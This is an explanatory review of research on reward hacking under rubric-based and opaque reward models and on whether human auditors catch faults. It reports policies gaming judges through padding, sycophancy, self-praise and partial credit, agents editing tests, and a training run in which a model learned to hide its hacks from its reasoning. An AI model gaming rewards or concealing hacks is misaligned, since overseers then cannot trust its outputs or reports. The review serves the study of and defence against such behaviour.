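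One run of each wouldn't be enough. Rudin and colleagues cite work in which changing only the random seed dramatically altered how the finished model behaved. Bewley and colleagues repeated their main experiment ten times, which is affordable for simulated jets but very expensive for large language models. Smaller models would cost less, but the answer might change with size. When Zhang and colleagues built SARM on a base model with 3 billion parameters, it scored well below the old Skywork model, but with 8 billion it scored slightly above.

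## Does an interpretable reward resist gaming in training?

A reward model that scores well on a benchmark can still fail in training. Early on, a policy can usually raise its reward most easily by writing better answers. Once those gains run out, it can raise the reward further by exploiting the reward model's errors, and its answers may get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

### How reward and quality part

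Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias here means reward for features that don't improve an answer, such as flattery. Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises average bias while average quality stays level or falls.

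Suppose a medical answer gains one point of quality for each of five important facts it includes. Each paragraph of padding lowers the quality by 0.1 points, but the judge scores it 0.2 points higher. A policy whose answers include only three of the facts can raise its score most by adding the other two. Once its answers include all five, it can raise its score only by padding. Ten paragraphs of padding raise the score from 5 to 7 and lower the quality from 5 to 4.

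In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in learned reward models, using a second reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rubric Dropout* that quality rose, peaked and then declined as optimisation continued. Miao and colleagues list many remedies that researchers later tried for opaque reward models, such as larger models, groups of models, cleaner preference data and corrections for length. These help, but Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

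Yang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak by update 600. If a judge were simply too strict or too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would still rise and fall together.

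### Tests that anyone can read

A rubric still relies on an opaque judge, so the judge might be to blame for all of this. Unit tests have no such judge. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. Suppose a policy must write a function that decides whether a number is prime, and it earns a reward of 1 for passing four tests:

| Input | Required output |
|---|---|
| 2 | prime |
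| 7 | prime |
| 9 | not prime |
| 15 | not prime |

A function that answers "prime" for every number not divisible by 3 passes all four tests, although it gets 3 and 4 wrong. A function that looks up these four inputs in a stored list also passes. This reward is fully interpretable, and the computer applies it without error, but passing four tests is only a proxy for writing a correct program.

A reader who notices that the tests include no even number above 2 can add one. The first function would then fail, but the second would only need a longer stored list to pass. Developers can hide the tests and generate new inputs for every attempt. This defeats the stored list, but a function that fails only on rare inputs could still pass. If the policy is an agent that can edit files, it may also be able to change the tests.

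Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking under programmed checks as mostly this kind of explicit rule-gaming. They find it more elusive under rubrics, where it takes forms such as sycophancy, self-praise and padding.

### New credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the credit a policy gains during training is false. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts with the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated

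exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it 25 updates earlier. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and all three stronger judges reject criteria that make up 4 of that weight, the rate is 40%.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
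|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The formula was equally readable in every run, so readability can't explain the difference between the columns. Changing the judge made the difference.

The 65% rate covers only new credit, so it doesn't mean that most of the policy's total reward was false. Real improvements also become scarcer late in training, which could raise the rate even if the policy gained false credit no faster. But the policy trained with the weak judge did get worse. Its HealthBench score peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by update 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept its gains. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so larger policies gamed the judge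 about as much.

These estimates are conservative because a credit counts as false only if all three stronger judges reject it. The judges can still share errors, though, and Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each setup.

Under the rubric that gave a reward of 0.7, a single false credit could make a flawed response score as high as a perfect one. The rubric's weights were 5, 3 and −2, and the response lost points only on the second criterion. Suppose that criterion is "states the maximum daily dose and warns against exceeding it", and the response gives the dose without the warning. If the judge credits it anyway, the reward rises from 0.7 to (5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 1.0.

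The optimiser that both research groups used compares each response with the others to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 15 responses score 0.7 and one scores 1.0 because of the false credit, that response has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. The advantage would be the same if the false credit added only 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference. When responses are otherwise tied, an error on a trivial criterion can therefore shift the policy as much as an error on a vital one.

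### What judges let through

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits and had language models describe and sort the reasons. The examples in this table are invented:

| Judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires a dose and a warning, and the response gives only the dose |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning about pregnancy, and the response only says to ask a doctor |
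| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion requires the risk of kidney damage, and the response mentions "side effects" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was to accept a criterion when the response met only one of its two requirements. The instructions already required the judges to accept a criterion only if the response met every part of it, so clearer instructions may not help much. Splitting such criteria in two might help more, because the judge would then check one requirement at a time.

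### When the rubric is at fault

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly will reward bad answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger judges compare the original model's responses with those of the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

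The judges without the rubric also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on separate qualities:

| Quality | Average change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

After training, the policy's responses were 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. This fits the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to criteria that reward including content. The policy met 27.6% of those criteria before training and 42.5% afterwards. For criteria that check for errors or unwanted content, the share it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

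The judges without the rubric were not entirely neutral, because they were told to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, which put long answers at a disadvantage. No doctor or patient compared the two models' answers. Still, the drop in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

The same policy's HealthBench score had risen during training. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to criteria about what a response includes, so a developer who relied on it as an independent check would have missed the problem. Developers probably need to check a rubric with something other than another rubric.

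A stronger judge still reduced the damage. Across the four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

### Which biases a policy finds first

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues therefore planted one bias at a time. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They tested each of the four biases on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

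In the medical runs, the policy began to exploit blessings at about update 68, particular words at 91 and self-praise at 460. Wang and colleagues explain this order with an odds ratio from the first 60 updates, which divides the odds of a feature appearing in good responses by its odds in poor ones. The ratio was 1.02 for blessings, 0.91 for particular words and 0.57 for self-praise. Self-praise was rarer in good responses than in poor ones, so the policy had less chance to learn that it raised the reward. The instruction-following runs showed the same order, and the policy was slowest to exploit the feature with the lowest ratio.

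If this holds more widely, training will first exploit the biases that most resemble quality, which readers are also least likely to question. The damage can be severe even when the bias is slow to appear. Training without a planted bias raised the medical score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

### Dropping criteria at random

Under a fixed rubric, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward at every update. Many rubrics also share generic criteria, such as "well-organized", so a policy can earn the same reward on thousands of prompts by opening every answer with a bulleted summary.

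Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called Rubric Dropout, which removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each update. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Randomly dropping criteria makes a lead on one criterion vary more than an equal lead spread across several. Suppose one response leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If training drops each criterion with a probability of 50%, both leads average 3 points. The first lead is either 0 or 6, so its standard deviation is 3, compared with about 1.2 for the second. Training should therefore pick up tricks that depend on one criterion more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

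The table gives Claude's scores for the model with 8 billion parameters. "Late" is the average over updates 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when training dropped half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping at the peak would have worked much better, but the training judge's score doesn't show when the peak has passed.

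In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria made the late score slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good. Another method, which gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. It may have concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to game.

Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a block, which further improved the results in both subjects and at all three model sizes. They ran each setup only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

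Rubric Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge, but it doesn't work on an ordinary reward model, which has no criteria to drop. Developers can get a similar effect by combining several ordinary reward models, though they then have to train and run all of them.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for missing or vague criteria before training starts. An attacking agent writes a seriously flawed response designed to get full marks. If the judge gives it full marks and another agent confirms the flaw, a repair agent revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewing agent approves the new criteria. The process repeats up to seven times.

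In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says the city is in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location.

On nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. The average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking agent only described possible flaws instead of writing out a flawed response.

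The researchers then trained three policies with each method's rubrics and compared them on five measures. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. For the smallest policy, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best rival method. The researchers call this indirect evidence that their method reduces reward hacking, because it is based on the quality of the finished policies.

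The method can repair only the flaws that the attacking agent finds, and a mistake by the agent that confirms flaws can end up in the rubric. A developer could attack an opaque reward model in the same way, but fixing it would usually mean retraining the network or editing its internal state, whereas a rubric can be fixed by adding a sentence that someone can check.

### Early warnings

To stop training near the peak, developers need a measure other than the training judge's score. They could use a stronger judge, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini in the dropout experiments.

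Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten responses to each prompt, and then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same responses without seeing the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

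In all four runs, this signal had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the reward from the three stronger judges, and the two peaked within 100 updates of each other. With the weak judges, the signal stopped improving midway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. But the signal can't detect a bad rubric. With the strong judge in medicine, it kept improving even as the policy got worse according to judges who didn't have the rubric.

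Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for reward hacking in the training logs. It compares responses from different points in training, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, and narrows down when the hacking began. It isn't told which bias the researchers planted. Over the six runs with reward hacking, its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 updates. Simpler monitors that examined each point in training separately missed the hacking in three of the six. The test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because every run contained reward hacking.

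A reward model can help detect reward hacking without being interpretable. Miao and colleagues train an ordinary single-score reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. They measure how far each new response lies from the original model's responses in the reward model's internal space, and flag it if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A flagged share well above 1% suggests reward hacking. This shows that responses have become unusual, but someone still has to read them to find out what the policy is exploiting.

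### A clear penalty in the wrong place

Developers can also apply a sensible rule to the wrong text. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's safety work on the model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

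Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. (The affected run was small and not part of any production model.)

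Almost anyone who read a rule against shortcuts would have approved it. The rule was applied to the wrong text, so a reviewer would have needed to check the code around the reward as well as the reward itself. The mistake was also hard to notice from the results, because it made the reasoning look cleaner and removed evidence that could have helped people catch the hacks.

### Are named criteria easier to game?

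A rubric may be easier to game because it gives the policy a short list of fixed targets, many of which recur across prompts. The policy is also a language model, so it may be good at satisfying written criteria once it knows them. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the untrained medical model the rubric, its responses earned a reward of 0.75 from the three stronger judges. No trained policy did as well without seeing the rubric. Some of that reward may come from meeting the criteria without giving a better answer, but a policy that found a copy of its rubric would have a large advantage.

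An opaque reward model provides no such list, but it still has errors, and over-optimisation appeared first in opaque models. It may also have more weaknesses, since nobody can inspect it for them.

Named criteria have the advantage of showing where gaming occurs. Yang and colleagues compared the two judges' verdicts criterion by criterion at update 600. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were giving credit for criteria that responses had not met. By Claude's verdicts, the science policy trained without dropout met 41.9% of the criteria that required comparisons, while the one trained with half the criteria dropped met 55.9%. On criteria that required examples, the difference was only about four points. The policy trained without dropout had neglected the more demanding content. Its late responses all ran to the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

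This breakdown shows a developer which criteria to rewrite, which a single rising score would not. But the breakdown depended on Claude's verdicts. The policy appeared to be improving according to GPT-4o-mini's own verdicts, so a developer who read only those would have missed the problem.

Nobody can yet say whether the easier targets or the easier diagnosis matters more, because none of these rubric experiments trained a second policy equally hard on an ordinary reward model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), by Viswanathan and colleagues, may come closer. However, Shan and Shao list its training method as direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy to preference pairs instead of repeatedly scoring new responses, so the policy has less opportunity to search for errors in the reward. The reward trees for simulated jets did slightly worse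 than neural networks under equal training, but instruments supplied their inputs, so the comparison did not test whether a policy could fool a judge.

The paired training runs that would measure any loss from making the reward readable could also show whether a readable reward resists gaming, if graders who hadn't seen the rubric scored both policies every 20 updates. Researchers could then compare each policy's peak quality and how quickly it declined afterwards.

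## Do people catch more faults in a model they can read?

Gaebler and colleagues spotted the positive weight on sycophancy by looking at it, but they had built the reward themselves and knew what every item meant. Their one success also doesn't show how many faults readers miss. Researchers can measure that by giving some people a readable model and others the same model with its workings hidden. Most such experiments have tested members of the public on models much simpler than a reward model.

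### Apartment prices, with and without the formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model, and most of the experiments used real Manhattan prices. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments with almost the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

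In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. To see whether people would catch a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were much better at guessing its predictions. The published test statistics imply an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups. But they followed the model no more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to copy it. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights usually stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't:

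| Experiment | People compared | Extra closeness to the bad prediction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Manhattan prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2: Prices cut to a tenth | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: Own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 |
| 4: No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: Warning about the unusual layout | 403 | 0.00 |

These effects are modest. An effect size of 0.37 means that if we picked one person who saw the weights and one who didn't at random, the one who saw them would stay closer to the bad prediction about 60% of the time.

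Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people with numbers, so they paid less attention to the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could predict the model's price well may also have anchored on the high price they had just predicted. The gap remained in the fourth experiment, which dropped the prediction step, so anchoring on that prediction can't be the whole explanation. A message pointing out the odd layout eliminated the gap for this apartment. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a gap of 0.16 remained, though that could be chance.

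The weights did help the researchers. They designed the unusual apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much extra bathrooms added to the predicted price, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. They were looking for a fault in the model, while the participants were trying to price apartments. Someone auditing a reward model is doing something closer to what the researchers did, although nobody measured how many faults the researchers would have missed without the weights.

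### When seeing inside helps

A more recent experiment found that people did catch more faults when they could see the concepts a model had detected. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had 363 people classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Some saw only the model's verdict, while others also saw which of six concepts it had detected, such as time pressure or a request to reply. The model was right on eight of each person's ten emails. On the two it got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict.

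The difference only just reached statistical significance, and overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 83% and 81%. But there is a plausible reason this result differs from those of the apartment experiments. A reader can compare "time pressure: detected" with the email and see that it is wrong. The apartment model's inputs were all correct, and its mistake came from a relationship that the formula left out.

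In a second study, 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. Bogani and colleagues conclude from the two studies that letting people change the concepts and see the model's prediction update can improve accuracy, but only if the task seems hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people actually use the feature. But people who choose to use it may already be more careful.

Readable models have made less difference elsewhere. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues had 280 people predict bicycle rentals with an additive model. The average error was 108.75 rentals for people who saw the model's graphs and 115.90 for people who didn't, a difference that chance could explain. Explanations can also make people too trusting. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study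 of more than 1,500 people by Bansal and colleagues, in which explaining individual recommendations made people more likely to accept them, even when the recommendations were wrong.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested fault-finding more directly in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*. They deliberately trained an additive model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that its graphs showed oddities such as more rentals in high winds. After studying the graphs and practising with feedback, 42 people tried to pick which range of a feature contained a large error. They chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Their own predictions also had a lower average error than the model's, at 99 rentals against 121.

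People missed two out of three faults, even though the faults were large enough to show on a graph. The study had no group without the graphs, so people may have found some of the faults through common sense about cycling. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a page of written guidance.

### Do people understand reward functions?

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared several ways of explaining rewards made of named features and weights. As the number of features grew, people reported more mental effort and understood the reward less well. Showing people the reward directly worked at every level of complexity, but explanations that gave all or nearly all of the information took more effort. For complicated rewards, grouping related features reduced the effort and supported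 understanding better than any other method except showing the reward directly.

A breakdown of the reward can also reveal a fault that doesn't show in the agent's behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes a game-playing agent that appeared never to attack friendly units, although its reward estimates still included damage to them. The cause was a training method that counted the agent's exploratory moves. Only eight participants pointed out the bug. All of them had seen the agent's expected reward split into parts, but at least 28 others saw the same breakdown and didn't mention the bug.

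Two robot studies tested the effect of telling people which part of a reward needs attention. In Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), 12 people taught a robot to carry a mug by moving its arm with their hands. The robot had to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid a laptop and people. Its earlier training had neglected one of these goals. Before each set of new demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, performed the path that scored best under its current reward, or named the feature it was uncertain about.

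The table shows how much the learned reward improved, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best paths:

| Guidance | Standard learning method | Researchers' preferred method for each condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| Robot showed its path | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| Robot named the feature | −0.017 | +0.021 |

The preferred method for named features included an instruction for the algorithm to use the new demonstrations mainly to learn about the named feature. Without that instruction, naming the feature brought no improvement. When the researchers gave the algorithm the same instruction in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. This suggests that much of the gain came from the instruction rather than from better teaching.

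Still, people who were told which feature the robot neglected overwhelmingly reported concentrating on it, whereas people who had only watched the robot often misidentified the feature. Auditors of a reward model therefore have reason not to rely on watching the policy, since they can see a failure and still infer the wrong cause.

In the second study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), another 12 people chose between pairs of simulated paths, ten pairs for each task. The researchers varied whether the robot named the neglected feature and whether it used the same knowledge to choose its questions. Each change significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced mental effort.

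However, directing people's attention to one feature can also make the reward worse. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because answers about that feature alone didn't show how to balance it against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. The researchers also made sure the robot always named the right feature, whereas an explanation that identifies the wrong part of a reward model could mislead an auditor.

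### Experts and different kinds of fault

Unlike these participants, engineers who audit a reward model can spend weeks on it, run tests and consult colleagues, and finding faults is their job. But even experts don't always use interpretability tools well. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), 11 data scientists used SHAP and a tool for additive models to look for common problems, such as missing values and duplicated data, and 197 data scientists answered a survey. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that many of these data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

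Experts may also explain away signs of a fault. The same paper describes a data scientist who responded to counterintuitive results by reminding colleagues that models don't approach data the way people do. That is true, but people can use the same reasoning to excuse almost any fault in a model.

In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), seven data scientists who build additive models at work looked for surprising patterns in one such model and edited its curves, then completed a usability survey and an interview. This design can show whether experts find an editing tool convenient, but not what share of a model's faults they find or whether their edits improve the model.

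Results for one task may not apply to another, because auditing a reward model combines several:

| Task | Example from a medical rubric | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a score | Working out what a reply will earn | Seeing a short formula helped a lot |
| Spotting a wrong value or weight | Sycophancy has a positive weight | Seeing concepts helped people overrule wrong verdicts on emails |
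| Noticing a missing criterion | Nothing covers drug doses | Seeing the weights usually made people slightly worse |
| Repairing the model | Adding a criterion for doses | Naming the neglected feature improved robots' rewards under some learning methods |

FICO's judges scored entries on the first task, which matters least for safety. The third task probably matters most, since policies learn to exploit whatever a rubric leaves out. A readable model might also mislead people on this task, because a tidy list of criteria draws their attention to the criteria it includes.

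Auditors could counter this by writing down what a good answer needs before they open the rubric, then comparing the two lists. In the third apartment experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer did any harm. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment also differed from the first two in other ways, but the precaution takes very little effort.

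### Too long to hold in mind

If a reader needs five minutes to check one item, the 329 items that Gaebler and colleagues wrote would take about 27 hours, less than a working week. SARM's 65,536 features would take more than two and a half years of full-time work. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 500 rubrics written for individual prompts, which averaged about 26 criteria each. At that average, the rubrics for their 12,519 medical training prompts would contain roughly 325,000 criteria and take about 13 years to check.

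Reading every item still wouldn't show how the items interact. Two criteria that are each reasonable can reward the same thing twice, or a response can make up for failing one by meeting the other. The 329 items form 53,956 pairs to consider.

Sampling helps with common faults. If 1% of rubrics share a serious fault, a reader who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. If only one rubric in 10,000 has it, the chance falls to 3%.

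### Making the reading manageable

Grouping criteria gives people less to read, but it can hide faults. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, chose groups automatically by maximising

I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

Here X is the original features, Y is the reward and Z is the group that a reader sees. The first term measures how much information the groups contain about the reward, and the second measures how much detail they keep about the features. A larger β gives simpler groups. In experiments on two tasks, simpler groups were associated with less mental effort, and groups that predicted the reward less accurately were associated with poorer understanding of the features.

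This method tends to put features with similar rewards together. If a rubric gave both warmth and sycophancy a weight of +2, the method might merge them into a group that looks like "pleasant manner, +2", and readers would not see that the rubric rewards sycophancy. Grouping criteria by subject would be safer, especially if the display highlighted any criterion whose weight differed from what its name suggests.

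Auditors could also divide the work by situation, checking medical prompts separately from coding prompts. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) found that people wrote rewards faster and got better results when they designed for one environment at a time. Checking a reward is a different task, but it also requires people to keep several goals in mind.

Gaebler and colleagues fixed the signs of weights in advance so that undesirable behaviour could not have a positive weight. This removes one kind of fault, so readers can spend their time on others. But a weight with the right sign can still be ten times too large, and the rule does nothing about a missing criterion.

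A language model could read all 325,000 criteria, and the attacking agent in *Rubric Armor* already searches for gaps this way. But an automated reader may miss the same errors that the judge misses.

A developer can measure how well any of these readers perform by planting faults for them to find. Suppose the developer secretly adds 20 faults to a reward model, and the auditors find 15 of them along with nine real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditors have found about 75% of the real faults, so there are probably about 12 in total and three remain. With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, so there could be between 10 and 18 real faults.

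The assumption that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones is optimistic, because developers can only plant faults they can think of, and the most dangerous real ones may be those that nobody has imagined. Developers should therefore plant several types of fault, for example by reversing some weights, deleting some criteria and making the judge misapply others. The 2025 exercise with 52 planted beliefs showed that this kind of test is possible for a policy.

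Researchers could use the same method to compare readable and opaque reward models. They would plant matching faults in both, such as a preference for flattery, and give two teams of engineers equal time to find them. One team would read the rubric and test its judge, while the other would use post-hoc tools and tests on the opaque model. The researchers would count false alarms as well as faults found, because a team could catch every fault by flagging everything. None of the human-subject experiments described here made this comparison.
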